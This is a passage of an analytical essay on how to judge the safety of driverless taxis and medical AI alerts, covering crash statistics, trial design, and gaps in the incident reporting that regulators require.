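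Two fatal crashes are too few to support either side. The magazine City Journal still counted only two after Waymo had driven 220 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have been in about four. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be between about a sixteenth of the human rate and nearly twice it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. Human drivers would be in about 36 fatal crashes over that distance, enough to detect a rate even half as high. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven far enough.

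The Argument instead judges the cars by more common outcomes, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. This approach is reasonable on city streets, where a crash that seriously injures one person could easily have killed another. Even if deaths fell by only half as much as injuries, the cars would save lives. The inference is weaker for faster roads, because Waymo's figures exclude freeways and, according to Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, its cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Liu also suspects that passengers in driverless taxis wear seat belts less often.

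### Compared with which drivers?

Driverless taxis in New York would mostly replace professional drivers, who may be safer than the average driver. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* describes a study by the campaign group and Hunter College that compared Waymo's national crash record with that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times as high.

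The second figure is unreliable. City Journal notes that it rests on three Waymo crashes, and that the study could not rule out equal rates. The definitions also seem to differ. Across all vehicles in New York, there were about 13 fatal or serious crashes for each fatal one. For professional drivers, the study counted 16 fatal or serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, which suggests that the taxi records left out most serious injuries. City Journal estimates that Waymo would be about eight times safer on a consistent definition, but this assumes that professional drivers have the same mix of injuries and deaths as everyone else.

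Professional drivers are the right comparison for a city deciding whether to license driverless taxis. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends requiring companies to make this comparison before they get a licence. The requirement would be fair only if the city recorded injuries the same way for both groups.

Crashes per mile also leave out the effect of more driving. On Waymo's figures, its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so a mile that replaces human driving prevents about 4.5 times as many injury crashes as an extra mile adds. The taxis would therefore increase injury crashes overall only if they added more than about 4.5 miles for every mile they replaced. Driving empty between passengers will not add nearly that much, since Open Plans found that Waymo's cars drive only about 15% further per passenger mile than New York's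 Ubers and Lyfts. Passengers who would otherwise have taken a train are a greater concern, because their whole journey is extra driving.

A driverless car can also do harm by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars froze and blocked major intersections. If a patient had died because a stopped car delayed an ambulance, Waymo's crash figures would not have included the death. A fair comparison would include emergency response times as well as crashes.

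### When a trial is worth the delay

RAND compared selling self-driving cars to everyone early with waiting until they were much safer. A third option is to introduce a system on a limited scale and measure the results, as Waymo has done in a few cities. This delays the benefits for most people, so it is worthwhile only if the evidence improves the later decision enough to justify the delay.

Suppose a new hospital alert has an 80% chance of averting ten deaths a month and a 20% chance of adding 15. On average, using it everywhere averts five deaths a month (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15). The hospitals could instead use it in half their wards for six months, which averts 2.5 a month on average, and then keep it only if it works. If the trial always gives the right answer, they avert eight a month from then on (0.8 × 10). Over T months, the expected numbers of deaths averted are

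immediate use: 5T

trial first: 6 × 2.5 + 8 × (T − 6) = 8T − 33.

The trial is better than immediate use if the hospitals would use the alert for more than 11 months. Over 60 months, the trial averts 447 deaths, compared with 300 for immediate use. Waiting six months without learning anything would avert only 270.

If the alert works, 30 people die during the six-month trial because their wards don't have it. If the alert is harmful, it kills 45 people on the wards that have it. On average, each month of the trial leads to 5.5 more deaths than making the right decision immediately, so the hospitals should end the trial once further results are unlikely to change the decision.

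Trials can also give the wrong answer. The next table assumes that the chance of error is the same whether the alert works or not:

| Chance of a wrong verdict | Months of use before the trial pays off | Deaths averted over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 447 |
| 10% | 14 | 388 |
| 20% | 25 | 328 |
| 25% | 66 | 299 |
| 30% | never | 269 |

Above about 27%, the hospitals would do better to trust their original estimate and use the alert at once. A small or badly designed trial can therefore be worse than no trial, even if it seems cautious.

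The type of error also matters. Suppose the hospitals demand such strong proof that they reject a good alert 30% of the time but never keep a bad one. Over 60 months, they would avert about 317 deaths. If they instead kept a bad alert 30% of the time but never rejected a good one, they would avert about 398. When an alert probably works, an unclear result is a reason to leave it on and keep collecting data.

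Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it has more reason to want a trial. If each added death counts double, immediate use is equivalent to averting only two deaths a month, and the trial overtakes immediate use after seven months instead of 11. People who count only what a comparison can show would also favour a trial, but they may reject the assumed 80% chance that the alert works. If that chance were only 50%, immediate use would add 2.5 deaths a month on average, and the trial would be better than both immediate use and never using the alert, provided the hospitals kept using a working alert for more than a month and a half after the trial.

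A regulator can also make such evidence impossible to collect. City Journal complains that New York State wants proof that driverless taxis are safe but requires a human behind the wheel. Waymo's permit for testing with safety drivers in New York City lapsed in March 2026. Regulators can learn from evidence gathered in other cities, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform on New York's streets and in its winters.

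### Do reporting rules see inaction?

A plan to change the threshold or withdraw a system works only if someone finds out when the system fails. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident counts as serious if an AI system causes certain harms, even indirectly and without a malfunction. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

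A missed alert can meet this definition. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a condition is missed. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must report the incident, a duty originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The company can report a missed alert only if it learns of it, which usually requires a hospital to notice that the software should have given a warning.

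US rules on medical devices are similar. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. But an alert designed to catch 80% of sepsis cases has not malfunctioned when it misses one of the other 20%. If a nurse spots the missed patient in time, the manufacturer may have nothing to report. Some software that only advises doctors does not legally count as a device.

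Public databases of AI incidents depend even more on someone noticing. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* draws on local news, the police and Waymo to describe a crash in Phoenix in November 2026. A speeding car hit one of the stopped taxis, and three people went to hospital. The crash was easy to find even though the taxis were not moving. A silent sepsis alert would probably enter such a database only after an inquest, a lawsuit or a news story.

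| Event | EU AI Act | US device rules | The Machine Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dies after a missed alert, and staff see the connection | Yes | Yes, if the software is a device | Probably only if it becomes public |
| Patient dies after a missed alert, but nobody sees the connection | No | No | No |
| Nurse notices in time despite a missed alert | No | Only after a malfunction | Unlikely |
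| Patient dies because the hospital never switched the alert on | No | No | No |

The largest gap is in the last row, because no reporting rule for AI systems covers people who die while a useful system is unavailable. Incident reports cannot fill this gap because there is no incident to report. Regulators could instead require companies and hospitals to audit a random sample of patients who received no alert and publish the estimated number of missed cases. Regulators that postpone a system could also publish a range for the harm they expect the delay to cause.

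### When "lives saved" becomes an excuse

Counting the victims of delay gives companies a convenient defence. A company whose product kills someone can say that the product saves more people than it kills, and that critics would let the people it saves die. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays the objection that a drug company cannot avoid trial rules by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds both this objection and the case for faster deployment compelling.

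The objection is strongest when nobody has tested the product, because road deaths do not show that a new car is safe, any more than cancer deaths show that a new drug works. It is weaker once there is good evidence of a benefit. Consent also matters. Patients agree to join a drug trial, but pedestrians do not agree to share the road with driverless cars. However, they did not agree to share it with human drivers either, and they seem to be among the people who gain most from driverless cars, because Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

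Koopman expects the public to judge driverless cars by individual incidents instead of their overall record, especially when those incidents endanger schoolchildren. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. A good overall record would not have justified leaving that fault alone. Waymo could fix it without taking the cars off the road, so the right comparison was with the same car after the fix. The comparison with human drivers applies when deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all.

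Evidence of safety should also count only for the system that produced it. Waymo's record does not show that Tesla's taxis are safe, and it may not show that Waymo's own next software update is safe. Koopman suggests resetting the mileage count after major updates. Applied strictly, that might mean no version ever drives enough miles to be shown safe, but more common outcomes, such as injury crashes, can reveal a sudden change much sooner. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. At that pace, its cars would be in nine or ten injury crashes a month, so a doubling would probably be clear within a month or two.

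Other people must be able to check a company's claim that its system saves lives. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which let the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety do much of the analysis itself. A company that keeps its mileage secret should get no credit for lives saved, because nobody else can calculate whether it saved any.

Companies should also have to count the harm they do in the same way as the good. The 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided are a statistical estimate, and nobody can name the people who would have been hurt. If a company can count those people, it should also count the unnamed people its system failed to help. A vendor that advertises lives saved by its sepsis alert would then have to publish an estimate of the patients the alert missed and the deaths that better software could have prevented.
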